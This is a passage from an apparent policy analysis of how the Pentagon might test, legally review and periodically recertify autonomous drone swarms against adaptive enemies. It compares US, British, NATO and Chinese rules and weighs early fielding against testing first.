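The draft would also put DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, in charge of ensuring that weapons work against adaptive adversaries. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, after staff cuts in 2025. The draft's provisions were committee proposals, and Congress could change or drop any of them in the final act.

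On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, and for a team called Project Agincourt to build it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to send the President its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach an initial capability by 1 October.

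Accounts differ on whether Congress must authorise the command. Vincent reports that a new combatant command requires authorisation by law. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the President can create one himself and notify Congress, though the command's special powers over budgets and buying may need legislation. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* cast doubt on whether the defence bill would support the command.

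The main assurance issue is who would test the swarms. The Senate committee's version of the command would have its own authority for operational testing, and National Law Review lists a joint task force that would both test and deploy autonomous systems. People who have to fight with a swarm have a strong reason to want it to work, and they know the enemy's latest tactics. But they are also under pressure to have something to deploy by October. An outside red team becomes more important if the same organisation tests and deploys the swarm.

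### Legal review and other countries' rules

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, obliges its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Britain and China are parties. The United States is not, but the directive requires a legal review whenever the department acquires or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. A weapon that needs senior approval gets a preliminary legal review before development and a full one before fielding.

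A lawyer has to consider whether the swarm can distinguish soldiers from civilians, which depends on what the opponent does. Trials that used only undisguised civilian traffic give no evidence of how well the swarm would do this on a street where somebody has put military markings on delivery vans. Lawyers therefore need the threat model and the list of unrepaired failures as well as the average accuracy.

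Legal reviewers may have little time to assess a swarm. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a Pentagon memo of September 2026 that sets a goal of completing legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of receiving the necessary information. Ten days could be enough for a familiar type of jammer, but it seems short for an intercepting swarm whose behaviour depends on what the attackers do.

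Other countries' published rules are mostly broader. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, rules out weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". A 2024 British defence directive, JSP 936, makes named senior officers responsible for managing an AI system's risks throughout its life. NATO adopted six principles in 2021. The one on reliability, like the American one, calls for testing within well-defined uses throughout a system's life. NATO leaves much of the certification to its members, so British and American swarms could follow the same principle but undergo very different tests.

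In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks, China proposed distinguishing unacceptable autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, free of human control throughout, impossible to terminate, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond what people expect. A swarm with a stop button would presumably not count as unacceptable, even if an enemy jammer made the button useless. The paper sets out a negotiating position and gives testers no standard to apply.

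*The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026) calls the international framework "contested and incomplete". The American directive is unusually specific about adversarial assurance because it includes enemy countermeasures in the scope of an approval. Allies who fly a joint swarm would benefit from agreeing on one threat model, whether or not they agree on principles.

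### Field early or test first?

One serious argument for fielding swarms quickly is that combat shows which countermeasures the enemy really uses. A test range has only the jammers its owner could obtain, which may not include what the enemy has built recently. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter from the leaders of Project Agincourt, who want competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems grow. They promise that nobody will declare a system "ready on paper".

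Waiting can also kill people, for instance if soldiers search a wood on foot while the swarm sits in a hangar. The counter-drone memo tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. The enemy won't wait, and according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, an April 2026 revision of American targeting doctrine envisages that the pace of war and adversaries' advances may require "completely autonomous systems".

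Those who favour testing first can reply that combat is a poor way to test a swarm. Nobody has an accurate record of what was on the ground, the weather and the enemy change at the same time, and wreckage is hard to examine from ten kilometres away. A clever opponent may also hold back its most effective countermeasure. A swarm could perform well enough for three months to justify ordering more, then fail everywhere in one night because the enemy had been studying it and found a flaw that all the drones share.

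Some mistakes also can't be undone. NOTUS reports that American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran, reportedly because of outdated data. The strike did not involve a swarm, and faster or slower drone testing might have made no difference to it. But it shows the harm an incorrect target can cause, and why promising to learn from a wrongful attack is a weak answer. In Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown University said that responsible AI should mean the same thing as operationally effective AI.

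A rough calculation shows where the two sides part. Suppose foot patrols lose two soldiers a month and a reconnaissance swarm would replace them. Three more months of testing then cost six lives. If the tests have a 30% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise kill ten people, they save three lives on average, so it is better to field the swarm now. If the swarm is armed and the flaw could kill 40, the tests save 12 and are worth the delay. Someone who puts the 30% at 5%, because test ranges are so unlike war, will want to field even the armed swarm. (A commander also can't lawfully treat civilian deaths as interchangeable with military losses, which the calculation ignores.)

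So the case for early fielding is much stronger when the swarm is unarmed, and when the tests are unlikely to find anything. Better tests strengthen the case for waiting, which gives a programme in a hurry an incentive not to improve them.

An army can get some of both. In December 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon involve testers in planning purchases and test in repeated rounds. The counter-drone memo allows temporary approvals when testing points to a low or manageable risk. An army could similarly field the swarm unarmed at first, within narrow limits, and arm it once its record justified that.

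Supporters of fielding the unarmed drones first may overlook that the enemy will capture some of them. If the armed version uses the same recognition software and radios, the enemy can study these for months before it arrives. Both sides learn from early fielding, and the side with the better laboratory may learn more. The armed version should therefore have separate keys and, where possible, different recognition software, and testers should assume from its first day that the opponent has examined the unarmed one.

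### When to test again

Somebody first has to notice that a retest is due. In October 2026 the GAO reported on a survey of officials in charge of ten Pentagon AI projects, three of whom did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The ten were a small selection from more than 300, and some were at an early stage. The office that is supposed to help them had filled three of its ten posts by February. Military Times reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI, to which the directive refers programmes, were unfinished in April.

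Events that should prompt a retest can go on the approval page in advance, with a default action for each:

| Event | What it puts in doubt | Until testers finish |
|---|---|---|
| New recognition or coordination software | Failure rates measured with the old version | Fly the old version |
| A supplier's update to a model or radio | The same, although nobody in the programme changed anything | Block the update |
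| A missing drone | The assumption that the enemy lacks the design and the keys | Replace the keys and treat the enemy as prepared |
| A new enemy tactic | The list of actions in the threat model | Stay away from places where the enemy has used it |
| A new area, season or kind of target | The conditions of the trials | Keep to the old limits |

The presidential memorandum gives programmes some support for blocking updates, because it requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval.

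The retest itself can follow the same steps each time:

1. Within hours, the commander decides whether the swarm flies under tighter limits or stays on the ground.
2. Engineers mark every line of the approval page that depends on what has changed.
3. Testers run the ordinary missions and all the stored attacks on both the old and the new version, including attacks the developers have never seen.
4. A red team searches for new failures, using the new software, the lost equipment or the enemy's new tactic.
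5. The original approver signs a new page with a new date, or lets the approval lapse.

When the swarm's software changes, it helps to run the old and new versions on identical missions. Suppose the old version fails in 50 of 1,000 simulated missions, and the new one succeeds in 30 of those but fails in 12 that the old one completed. The failure rate drops from 5% to 3.2%, but an opponent may be able to cause the 12 new failures on purpose. Engineers should therefore examine each of them before treating the lower failure rate as an improvement.

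The directive requires tests of changed software to show that critical safety features have not degraded. If a change lets a weapon move between modes in a new way, the whole system may need operational testing again. For a swarm, even a three-line code change that adds a route from "hold" to "continue unarmed" could require this. An AI tool may now write some of that code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that rules in force since September 2026 treat AI-generated code as unverified input and require a person to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function.

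The directive calls for developers to be able to reprogram a weapon rapidly, and in a drone war they may need to do so every week. If a full red-team search takes 30 days, the swarm will be four updates ahead of the tested version by the time the search ends. Automated tests can run overnight on every update. The full search could be repeated every few months and after any change to how swarm members trust each other, recognise targets or release weapons. A simple monitor that stays the same across updates limits the damage from flaws missed between full searches.

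Captured drones need a different schedule, because they are bound to happen. If one mission in five ends with a drone missing over enemy ground, the chance of losing at least one in 20 missions is

1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 99%

The example approval covers only an opponent who has not studied a captured drone, so it would probably expire within weeks of regular flying. Replacing the keys doesn't restore the approval, since the enemy still has the software. A programme that intends to fly often should therefore have its claim against a prepared opponent ready before the first mission. After a loss, the red team can start work on an identical drone the same day and try to stay ahead of the enemy's engineers.

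New tactics are the hardest to recognise because they may look like bad luck. Clues include more "unknown" verdicts from the mission monitor, more expelled members, and repeated detours in one valley. Staff should ask for a retest when such counts rise, without waiting for proof of a hostile cause. Under the counter-drone memo, a service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. This reasonably avoids duplicate paperwork, but a similar rule for swarms should explicitly count a change in the enemy's behaviour as material.

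If testers have not finished by the date on the approval, it should lapse. Otherwise, a programme could keep flying an outdated swarm by being slow to test it. A commander who can't do without the swarm can submit a written request for a short extension that names the untested change in the first line.
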